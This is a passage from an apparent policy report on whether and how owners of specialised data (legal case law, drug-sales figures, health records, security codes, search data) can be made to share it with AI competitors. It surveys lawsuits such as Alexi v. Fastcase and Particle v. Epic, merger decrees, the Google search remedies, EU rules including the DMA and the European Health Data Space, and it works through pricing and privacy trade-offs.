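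Leon scheduled a hearing for July 8, but no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Winning the contract claims would now do little to restore Alexi's data supply, because the license expires on January 1, 2027, and renews for a year at a time only if neither company objects. A complete victory would bring Alexi damages and a few weeks of new judgments. The backfile option may be worth more. Alexi says that Fastcase now admits the option survives termination, but Alexi also says that Walters told potential buyers they would not get the data. Alexi would have to win the merger claim to get a continuing supply from an unwilling owner, and the court has not yet begun to examine that claim.

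### Clio v. ROSS

Clio inherited another old license through the same chain of mergers. In June 2026 Andrew Arruda, a co-founder of Ross, wrote to Clio's chief executive that Ross was restarting and wanted to resume receiving the daily case law it had licensed from Casemaker in 2017. Clio refused. On October 22, after four months of letters, Clio asked a federal court in Virginia to declare that it owes Ross no further updates. Ambrogi notes that Clio is not trying to stop Ross from relaunching and does not challenge Ross's rights in the judgments Ross already has.

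The legal question is whether the update service is still in effect. It renewed automatically every three years unless Ross gave notice. Ross's platform went offline on January 31, 2021. Nine days later a Fastcase executive asked Arruda whether Fastcase should pause its invoices, and he replied that things were "on pause for now" while Ross fought Thomson Reuters. Ross says that this suspended the whole arrangement, and that the service renewed in 2023 and 2026 and runs to 2029. Clio says that the emails concerned only invoices, that only a signed document could change the contract, and that Ross had stopped paying by the middle of 2020. The two sides also disagree about whether nine wire transfers in 2019 and 2020 paid for this license or for a separate one covering statutes.

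The money at stake is small for Clio, which investors value at $5 billion. At $12,500 a quarter, Ross's arrears since mid-2020 would come to about $325,000. Ross has offered to pay what it owes, but Clio won't send a bill. Clio may not want to be bound by the price that a struggling competitor of Westlaw agreed to in 2017. But the refusal also fits the prediction that a data seller finds licensing less attractive once it belongs to a company that sells AI. Neither Casemaker nor Fastcase had much AI of its own to protect when it signed.

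Ross has not so far accused Clio of an antitrust violation, and it would have a difficult case. Courts now publish most new opinions online, and other companies collect them, so a newcomer can get the missing years elsewhere more easily than any other part of American case law.

### Drug sales and patient records

#### Veeva and IQVIA

Veeva, a California company, sells software that drug makers use to manage their sales representatives and their records on doctors. Many of its customers also buy data from IQVIA, the successor to IMS Health, the company in the German map case. IQVIA sells figures on prescriptions and drug sales, as well as a reference database of doctors. It refused to let customers load data they had paid for into certain Veeva products.

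IQVIA sued Veeva in January 2017, accusing it of stealing trade secrets by using IQVIA's data to improve a competing database. Veeva countersued, claiming that IQVIA was abusing its dominance in data to push customers toward IQVIA's software. In 2018 the judge let Veeva's antitrust claims proceed. In August 2025 the companies dropped all their claims and announced a partnership that lets customers use IQVIA's data in Veeva's software, so no court decided whether IQVIA's earlier refusal to allow this was illegal.

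The IQVIA dispute is a close parallel for specialized AI, because the customers already had the data and wanted to use it with another company's tool. A law firm that subscribes to Westlaw and wants Harvey to search it is in the same position. IQVIA's concern was also serious, because a software company that handles a rival's data every day has many chances to learn from it, and AI makes this easier to do and harder to detect.

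Veeva kept growing despite IQVIA's refusal. Its revenue passed $2 billion a year during the case, and it started selling its own prescription data. This suggests that withholding data can influence customers' choices for years without giving the owner control of the software market. But Veeva had a large existing business that didn't depend on IQVIA and could afford to litigate for eight years, whereas Alexi was laying off staff within two months.

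#### Particle Health and Texas against Epic

Particle Health, a New York start-up, retrieves patient records for other companies through a national exchange network. In 2024 Epic cut off some of Particle's customers, saying they had requested records under the rules for treating patients but wanted them for other purposes. Particle sued that September, claiming that Epic's real aim was to protect its own product for health insurers, which need records to pay claims and check the quality of care.

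In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald let part of Particle's suit against Epic go ahead, including claims of monopolization, attempted monopolization and monopoly leveraging, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). Leveraging means using a monopoly in one market to gain power in another, which is almost exactly what critics of data owners allege. The ruling establishes only that the conduct Particle alleges would be unlawful if it occurred. Particle must still prove that it did, and Epic's privacy justification would be a strong defense if the facts support it.

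Texas sued Epic in December 2025 under state law, alleging that Epic maintains an illegal monopoly over electronic health records and limits parents' access to their children's records. Epic says that doctors and health systems decide on parents' access.

In both cases, the records belong to hospitals and patients, to the extent that anyone owns them, and federal rules limit a vendor's freedom to block their exchange. Epic's power comes from running the systems that carry the records. This control is less exclusive than Thomson Reuters' control of its headnotes, but it may be more effective, because a hospital that wants to share its records still needs Epic's software. Both cases concern individual patients' charts, and neither would give access to Cosmos, Epic's pool of records.

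### Security codes and chemical abstracts

Almost every American stock and bond has a CUSIP number, a nine-character code that banks and brokers use to confirm they are trading the same security. The American Bankers Association owns the system. S&P Global ran it until 2022, when FactSet bought the business for about $1.9 billion. In March 2022 a group of investment firms filed a class action. They alleged that the operators had used a baseless claim of copyright in the codes to make firms pay for a license, even firms that had received the codes from another data supplier. The judge dismissed some of the claims in 2023 and let the rest proceed.

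The plaintiffs in the CUSIP lawsuit object to the price of the numbers, since nobody has refused to supply them. Their argument that the numbers can't be copyrighted looks strong, because a short code assigned by a system leaves little room for creativity. The Third Circuit denied protection to a manufacturer's part numbers for that reason in 2004. CUSIP numbers are valuable because other firms use them. Bloomberg offers a free alternative, but a firm that adopted it would still need CUSIP numbers to deal with banks that hadn't. Better AI would not remove that dependence, because it comes from a shared convention and not from the data's value for training models.

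*Dialog v. American Chemical Society* is the oldest dispute of this kind in science. Dialog ran an online service for searching hundreds of databases, including Chemical Abstracts, the society's index of the world's chemistry literature. The society supplied Dialog with the index entries but offered the abstracts, which chemists used to decide which papers to order, only on its own network. Dialog sued in 1990, claiming that the society was using its monopoly over chemical information to win the market for online searching. The society replied that Dialog owed it royalties. The two sides settled in 1993.

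This was partial foreclosure through editorial material, at least thirty years before the dispute over headnotes. Chemists could still find papers on Dialog but had a reason to search elsewhere. The settlement left no ruling for later plaintiffs to cite. A rival today could get around such a refusal by using a language model to summarize the papers, an option Dialog lacked, but it would need permission to read them.

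### How the disputes have ended

| Dispute | What the complaining side wanted | Main legal ground | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feist and Rural | Telephone listings | Monopolization | Won at trial, lost on appeal in 1992 |
| Dialog and the American Chemical Society | Abstracts of chemistry papers | Monopolization | Settled in 1993 |
| Ross and Thomson Reuters | Westlaw's database without its search tool | Tying | Lost before trial |
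| Veeva and IQVIA | Customers' right to use IQVIA's data in Veeva's software | Monopolization | Settled in 2025, with access |
| CUSIP class action | Use of security codes without a fee | Monopolization | Part survived a motion to dismiss |
| Particle and Epic | Patient records | Monopolization and interference with contracts | Part survived a motion to dismiss |
| Texas and Epic | An end to Epic's restrictions on records | State antitrust and consumer law | Filed December 2025 |
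| Alexi and Fastcase | Daily case law and the backfile option | Contract and merger law | Emergency order refused |
| Ross and Clio | Daily case law | Contract | Filed October 2026 |
| Casetext class action | Compensation for the loss of a cheap competitor | Merger law | Filed October 2026 |

None of the ten disputes has produced a lasting court order that gave a rival the data. Veeva is the only rival known to have got what it asked for, and it did so by agreement. Ten lawsuits are too few to estimate a success rate. They are also not a random sample, because companies that get a license after a threatening letter and start-ups that can't afford a lawyer leave no public record.

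No court has decided whether an owner of domain data must license it to an AI company, and the newest cases are unlikely to settle the question. Law360 reported in October on a complaint over Casetext, but the law firm suing was a customer, not a company seeking a license. Clio and Ross are arguing about whether an old contract still exists.

Monopolization claims have the worst record of any concluded so far. Merger law looks more promising because a plaintiff need only show that a purchase may substantially lessen competition, but it works best against owners that bought their data recently. Clio is exposed to such a claim because it bought vLex only last year. LexisNexis has owned most of its archive for decades, so a start-up it turned away would have no recent purchase to challenge.

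Contracts decide more of these disputes than antitrust law does. When Fastcase sued, Proskauer noted that the case may show how courts read broad phrases such as "commercial use" and "internal research" once generative AI is involved. A start-up negotiating today would want a license that explicitly mentions AI products and lasts longer than a year. It would also want an option like Alexi's to buy the backfile, because a buyer that had exercised it would own a copy that no later owner of Fastcase could take back.

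## Court orders and laws that require data to be shared

Few rivals have won access to a domain corpus by suing its owner, but governments have sometimes made owners share data. Competition authorities have demanded access before approving a merger or closing an investigation. A US judge ordered Google to share search data after ruling that it had broken the law, and legislators have written rules on access to search data, health records and data from connected devices. Every access remedy must specify who gets which data, at what price and for what use, and someone must check that the owner complies.

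### Merger settlements

In 1996 Thomson, the Canadian publisher that later became Thomson Reuters, bought West for about $3.4 billion. The US Justice Department and seven states accepted the deal on condition that Thomson sell more than 50 legal publications and license West's page numbers to any publisher. The fee was to start at 4 cents a year for every 1,000 characters of text and rise to 9 cents. A publisher with a database of a million judgments averaging 15,000 characters would pay $600,000 a year at first and $1.35 million a year later, only to mark where West's pages began.

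The judge who reviewed the settlement objected to the page-number terms and approved an amended version in February 1997. Less than two years later, the Second Circuit ruled in *Matthew Bender* that competitors could use the numbers without a license, a result the Justice Department had supported. The sale of publications had a more lasting effect, but several of the best-known titles, including an annotated edition of the federal statutes, went to LexisNexis. The decree thus strengthened Westlaw's main rival without creating a third large competitor, and the same two companies still lead the market.

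Thomson's purchase of Reuters in 2008 raised a similar problem in finance. The Justice Department and the European Commission made the companies sell copies of several databases, including company accounts, analysts' earnings forecasts and brokers' research reports. Thomson Reuters could keep using the originals. FactSet bought the copy of Thomson's company accounts for roughly $60 million and built its own staff to collect new figures. FactSet's yearly revenue has since grown from under $600 million to more than $2 billion. The copied database can explain only part of that growth, but FactSet is a serious competitor in the market that worried the authorities.

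Selling a copy suits domain data well because the buyer doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill after the handover, and no judge has to set a yearly fee. But the buyer must be able to afford the updates. A start-up of Alexi's size could have used a copy of Fastcase's case law, but might have struggled to maintain a copy of a citator. Another limit is that authorities can demand a copy only when the owner wants to merge. When the London Stock Exchange Group bought Refinitiv, the former Thomson Reuters finance business, in 2021, the Commission accepted a ten-year promise to keep supplying rivals with certain indexes, benchmarks and trading data rather than require a copy.

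### Codes for identifying securities

Two European Commission investigations concerned codes rather than whole databases. In both, the company offered commitments, and the Commission made them binding without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

S&P, which then assigned the international numbers (ISINs) of American securities, charged European banks for using them even if the banks had received them from another data supplier. In 2011 it agreed to stop charging those banks and to sell data companies a plain daily feed for $15,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. The commitments lasted five years and applied only in Europe. American firms kept paying for the related CUSIP numbers, and some of them sued in 2022.

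Thomson Reuters had its own codes for retrieving prices from its live feed. Banks wrote the codes into their software, and their contracts prohibited them from using the codes to fetch prices from a competitor, so changing supplier meant rewriting that software. In 2012 Thomson Reuters agreed to sell customers a license for that use and to let outside developers build switching tools. Morningstar, a competing data company, challenged the agreement, arguing that data sellers like itself still could not get a license, but the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in 2016.

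S&P's commitments clearly cut costs for European banks. The effect of the Thomson Reuters commitments is harder to see, and Bloomberg and the former Thomson Reuters business are still the two largest suppliers of financial data. Codes are an easy case for compulsory sharing because they cost almost nothing to create and need little updating. The nearest equivalent in legal research would be a right to use Westlaw's topic numbers, which would help a law firm move its files to another product but would not give that product any headnotes.

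### The US judgment against Google

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. His remedies decision of September 2025 requires Google to give "qualified competitors" some of its web index and some of its records of how people interact with search results, but no advertising data (Fortune, 2025). The remedies last six years, and a technical committee helps enforce them. Competitors pay the marginal cost of supplying the data and receive only one copy of the index data. To qualify, companies, including generative AI developers, must meet security standards and show that they plan to compete in search.

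Google's scale is the reason for requiring it to share data. Of the 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing over seven days, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4 percent only on Bing, according to trial evidence reported by Rijo (2026) in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*. Any search engine can handle common searches easily, but Google has an advantage on rare ones because it has seen which results people chose and Bing has not.

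Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to postpone the sharing. According to Storyboard18's *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling*, it argued that it could never recover trade secrets once they were shared, even if it won the appeal. Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer advocacy group, opposed the delay. Mehta denied the request in May, though Google can ask again. He denied it only because sharing was still months away and nobody had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes him.

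Google's appeal could remove the remedy altogether. Google wants the appeals court to reverse the finding that it broke the law, arguing in its brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government has also appealed, because Mehta still lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about how to carry out the order. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), Vaheesan, who works for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, says the remedies are far too weak for the offense.

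Mehta ordered Google to share data as part of the remedy for its illegal payments for default placement. He did not decide that refusing to share data was itself illegal. An American court could use the same reasoning against an owner of domain data that broke the law in some other way. If Alexi proved that Clio's purchase of Fastcase was illegal, a judge could order Clio to license case law without deciding whether owners have a general duty to deal. The judgment does not help a company seeking data from an owner that has simply never licensed anything.

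The kind of data also differs. Google's usage records are a by-product of people's searches, while headnotes and citators are copyrighted work that an owner pays people to write.

### Search data in Europe

The EU reached a similar result through the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for very large online platforms that it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google has had to comply since March 2024.

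Google's first offer shows how an owner can provide access that is of little use. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dataset released quarterly that was on average four and a half months old when buyers received it. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This protected privacy but removed the rare searches, which were the ones rivals needed. By the Commission's count, it removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries, and there was no meaningful uptake.

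On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted binding measures, explained in its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google must provide the data it uses to improve its own search, as far as is technically feasible and after changes to protect the people searching. Each recipient can have access for up to five years and may use the data only to improve search, not to train general-purpose AI models. AI chatbots that search the web are eligible. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), sharing must start in January 2027, and a decision of this kind carries no fine.

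Google challenged the European Commission's order to share search history data at the EU's General Court on September 29 and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google says the order would expose "private search history without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

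An order to share domain data could fail as Google's first offer did. A legal publisher could promptly hand over millions of old judgments but leave out unpublished rulings, or send new decisions a month late, making the data nearly useless to a litigator. The order would have to specify coverage and timing in as much detail as the Commission's measures, which took two years of talks to produce and are set out in a 300-page decision.

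### Laws on health records, devices and dependent companies

The European Health Data Space comes closest to a law giving outsiders access to a specialized field's data. The regulation took effect in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use (uses other than treating the patient) apply to most kinds of data from March 26, 2029, and to genetic and some other data from 2031. Hospitals and other data holders will then have to make records available through national bodies that issue access permits. Companies can apply, and permitted purposes include research and the training and testing of medical AI. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or insurance decisions.

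Permit holders will work on the records inside a secure computing system and may take out only results that do not identify anyone. Fees cover the costs of the access body and the data holder, but not lost profit. Patients can opt out. If the law works as written, a start-up could train on records from many European hospitals without owning any of them. The law will not provide access to Epic's Cosmos, whose records come mostly from American patients.

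American rules against "information blocking" come from a 2016 law and have applied since April 2021. They prohibit record-system vendors, health information exchanges and care providers from unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. Vendors and exchanges face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A vendor that charges for access can recover its costs and make a reasonable profit, but can't base the fee on whether the buyer is a competitor. The rules directly address the kind of refusal that critics of data owners fear, but they cover only identifiable records, so a de-identified pool such as Cosmos falls outside them.

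Enforcement was slow. Penalties for vendors became possible in September 2023. Two years later, the Department of Health and Human Services had not announced any but promised to act more vigorously. In December 2025 it proposed to state explicitly that the rules cover access by automated software, including AI. A private company has had more success. Real Time Medical Systems analyzes nursing home records kept in PointClickCare's software. PointClickCare began blocking Real Time's automated access with puzzles that neither Real Time's software nor its staff could solve. Real Time sued under Maryland's unfair competition law and relied on the information-blocking rules to show that the conduct was unfair. In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit upheld a preliminary order against the blocking.

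The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, lets the owner or user of a connected product, such as a tractor or a glucose monitor, have its data sent to another company. The recipient may not use the data to build a competing device, and companies designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act may not receive it this way. The Act covers a product's readings but not the conclusions the manufacturer draws from them. It would help a medical AI company get glucose levels from patients who agree, but it would not help a legal start-up. National authorities enforce the Act, and several countries were late in appointing theirs. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would give manufacturers more grounds to refuse to share data if trade secrets might leak outside the EU.

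German competition law goes further on paper. Since January 2021, a company that needs data controlled by another can count as dependent on that company. Refusing to provide access in return for adequate compensation can then be unlawful, even if nobody has ever traded in that data and the owner is not dominant. A German start-up would therefore not have to meet the strict indispensability test that EU law applies when a dominant owner refuses access. But the provision has not yet led to a prominent order to share a domain corpus, and a court would have to decide what price is adequate.

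| Instrument | Who gets access | To what | Price | Main limit on use | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and West decree, 1996 | Any publisher | West's page numbers | Set fee per 1,000 characters | None on competing products | Justice Department and court |
| Thomson and Reuters, 2008 | Approved buyers | Copies of financial databases | Negotiated sale | None on competing products | Justice Department and European Commission |
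| S&P commitments, 2011 | European banks and data companies | Numbers of US securities | Free to banks; $15,000 a year for a direct feed | Europe only | European Commission |
| Thomson Reuters commitments, 2012 | Customers and toolmakers | Right to use its codes with other feeds | License fee | Not open to rival data sellers | European Commission |
| Google judgment, 2025 | Qualified competitors | Part of the search index and user data | Marginal cost | Competing in search | Technical committee and court |
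| DMA, Article 6(11) | Search engines and AI chatbots with search | Queries, clicks, views and rankings | Cost of sharing plus a capped return | No training of general-purpose AI | European Commission, with audits of recipients |
| European Health Data Space | Permit holders | Health records in a secure system | Costs | Approved purposes only | National access bodies |
| Data Act | Users and companies they choose | Readings from connected products | Costs, plus a margin from larger companies | No competing device | National authorities |
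| German competition law | Companies that depend on the data | Data they need | Adequate compensation | Decided case by case | Federal Cartel Office and courts |
| US information-blocking rules | Patients, care providers and others with a lawful purpose | Identifiable health records | Costs plus a reasonable profit | Privacy law | Department of Health and Human Services |

### Setting a price

Most of these orders and laws base the price on the cost of sharing the data, which leaves out the business an owner loses to its licensee. The hypothetical example below shows how much difference this choice makes.

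A hypothetical publisher sells an AI research assistant to 60,000 lawyers and earns $1,500 a year from each, after running costs. Its editors cost $30 million a year, so its profit is $60 million. A regulator makes it license its editors' notes to a start-up that will attract 10,000 lawyers, 4,000 of them from the publisher. The start-up will earn $700 a year per customer, or $7 million, before paying for the notes. Supplying the notes costs the publisher $500,000 a year, including a return on the equipment. Losing the 4,000 customers costs it another $6 million a year.

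| What the fee covers | Yearly fee | Start-up's profit | Change in publisher's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sharing | $0.5 million | $6.5 million | −$6.0 million |
| Cost of sharing, and a share of the editors' pay by number of customers | $5.0 million | $2.0 million | −$1.5 million |
| Cost of sharing, and lost profit | $6.5 million | $0.5 million | None |

Economists call the fee in the last row efficient component pricing. It is much the same as the benchmark Steven Salop proposed for antitrust cases, and it has the same drawback for a rival that mainly takes the owner's customers. If 5,000 of the start-up's customers came from the publisher instead of 4,000, the fee would be $8 million, more than the start-up could pay. In 1994 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, let a telephone company charge a competitor for lost profit, but US telephone regulators rejected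 the idea in 1996.

The Commission based the price of Google's data on the cost of sharing it, plus a return no higher than Google's cost of capital. Recipients split the common costs equally, so each pays less as more join. If those costs were €2 million a year, four recipients would pay €500,000 each and ten would pay €200,000 each. The fee doesn't depend on the recipient's revenue, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Google may ask for an additional margin from recipients as large as gatekeepers.

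A low price gives the owner a reason to supply bad data. The holder of a patent that every phone maker needs wants more licensees and is tempted to overcharge them. *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, points out that Google has more to gain from delay and poor quality, because its licenses would earn it almost nothing and would strengthen its competitors. In the example, each year of delay would be worth $6 million to the publisher under the first fee and nothing under the last. The share-of-costs fee is a reasonable compromise, but someone would have to check how much the publisher spends on its editors.

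The EU's search measures are weak on auditing Google, the company that must share its data. Recipients must pass independent audits before they get any data and every year afterwards, but Google reports its own costs and filters. Aurélien Mähl of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that hopes to receive the data, complained in October that no outside auditor checks them. The Wolters Kluwer post makes the same criticism and adds that European telephone regulators built their own cost models instead of relying on the companies' figures. A legal publisher would be harder to audit than Google, because the same editors write notes for its books, its website and its AI.

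### Paying for new data

The objection that forced sharing weakens the incentive to maintain a database depends partly on how many rivals get access. If only one start-up got access, the publisher in the example would still make a profit of $54 million a year, even with the lowest fee, and would have no reason to dismiss its editors. But ten such start-ups would take 40,000 of its customers. The remaining 20,000 would bring in $30 million, just enough to pay the editors, so an eleventh start-up would make the notes unprofitable.

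If each start-up also paid its share of the editors' cost, the ten together, with 100,000 of the 120,000 customers, would pay $25 million of the $30 million. The publisher would keep a profit of $25 million, and each start-up would still earn $4 million. The objection is therefore mostly about price, because it is decisive against a marginal-cost fee for an editorial layer but weak against a fee that includes part of the cost of writing it.

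The Commission lets Google claim an extra margin if it shows that its own commercial use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it. That is unlikely for search, which advertising funds. But the owner of a citator or a set of expert labels could easily fail to cover its costs once several rivals had access, and the extra margin would then become the norm.

A law could also protect the incentive by requiring owners to license only old editorial material for training, leaving them the current version to sell. Two-year-old headnotes would be almost as useful as current ones for training a model to match questions with passages, since legal writing changes slowly, but they would be much worse for retrieval. Owners would lose some of their advantage in training, which appears to be small in the legal market anyway, and keep most of what lawyers pay for.

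None of the past remedies is a good test of the objection. FactSet bought a single copy, and the page numbers and security codes cost little to maintain. The European Health Data Space may provide the first real evidence, but hospitals need to record diagnoses for treatment and billing, so they will probably keep doing so whatever the fee.

### Privacy

Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing patient records and a serious one for usage records, but it is rarely an issue for court judgments, which are mostly public, or for company accounts.

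Protecting people's privacy removes detail from the data that the Commission's search measures require Google to share. Google removes names, account details and exact times, and drops queries that contain rare terms such as street addresses. It then includes a record only if at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language, up from 50 in the draft measures. Google also has to split each person's searches into groups of at most three, because a longer sequence can reveal who someone is. In 2006, journalists identified people by reading sequences of supposedly anonymous searches that AOL had released.

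Those steps would make medical data nearly useless for training models like Epic's Comet. These models learn from the order of events over a patient's whole history, so they would learn very little from a chart cut into groups of three events. Records of rare diseases, for which a large collection matters most, would disappear first. Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, wrote to the Commission in May that the search measures might not transfer easily, or be sufficient, in different circumstances.

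The European Health Data Space avoids the problem by keeping the records in a secure system and letting developers train models there. But developers may have trouble taking a trained model out, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If access bodies decide that a model like Comet can reveal patients' details, the company that trained it might never be able to sell it. The search measures address a milder version of this risk by requiring recipients to check, before releasing a model, that it doesn't reproduce the shared data.

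The privacy concern is real, but owners also have a commercial reason to stress it. Google's first dataset shows how one filter can both protect people and frustrate competitors. A sensible check is whether the owner uses the data more freely than it would let others use it under equivalent safeguards. Lawyers' search histories would be a hard case even with this check, because they can reveal a client's strategy, and a legal database has far fewer users than Google, which makes individuals easier to identify.

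### Who would benefit

Compulsory access may mostly help companies that are already very large. OpenAI, whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, could use the European search data. If courts made Thomson Reuters license its headnotes to anyone at cost, the most capable buyers would be the AI laboratories that already supply models for its assistant CoCounsel. Lawyers might get better and cheaper tools, but two or three developers of general-purpose AI could end up controlling the market.

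Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep data-sharing rules from strengthening the largest firms. The Data Act bars gatekeepers from receiving shared data. The search measures let gatekeepers receive search data at a higher price and bar all recipients from using it to train general-purpose models. That ban would also suit domain data, since a license could limit use to a product for legal work, for example. It would be hard to enforce, though, because an AI lab may use the same model for that product and everything else.

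Excluding the largest companies also has a drawback, because they are the rivals most likely to challenge the data's owner. But they need access least, because they could easily pay to rebuild a collection such as American case law. An access remedy does the most good when it reaches companies that can build a good product but can't afford to recreate the data.

The rules for admission can easily exclude those companies. To get Google's search data, a company must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must either have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. The Wolters Kluwer post objects that this shuts out technically excellent newcomers with little capital. The user threshold would make little sense in a specialized market, because even a tool that every tax lawyer in a small country used daily would fall short of it.

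### Publishing the data instead

Governments can avoid most of these problems by producing the data themselves and giving it to everybody. No owner then has a reason to delay, and nobody has to calculate lost profit. On the rough figures used earlier, collecting American judgments from printed volumes and keeping the collection current would cost about $1.55 million a year over ten years, or a little over a dollar a year for each of the country's 1.3 million lawyers. Courts could reduce the cost by publishing every new decision in a standard format. Britain's National Archives has published judgments online since 2022, though analyzing them in bulk by computer requires a free license.

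Public bodies can also maintain editorial data. The US National Library of Medicine assigns subject headings to articles in its medical index and publishes them for free, and software has done nearly all of this work since 2022. A public citator is a plausible next step now that models can label citations cheaply. It would be useful even if it didn't match Shepard's, since it would mainly weaken the owners' bargaining position and give start-ups something to build on.

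Public provision works badly for data that only private companies hold. A government could buy headnotes or drug companies' protein structures, but it would have to negotiate a price with the owner, and taxpayers would pay. Public funding can also stop, as it did for the US collection of clinical guidelines in 2018.

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers. Four drug companies helped pay to sequence the volunteers' genomes and in return got nine months' exclusive access to the results. After that, any approved researcher, including those at competing companies, could apply to use the data for a modest fee.
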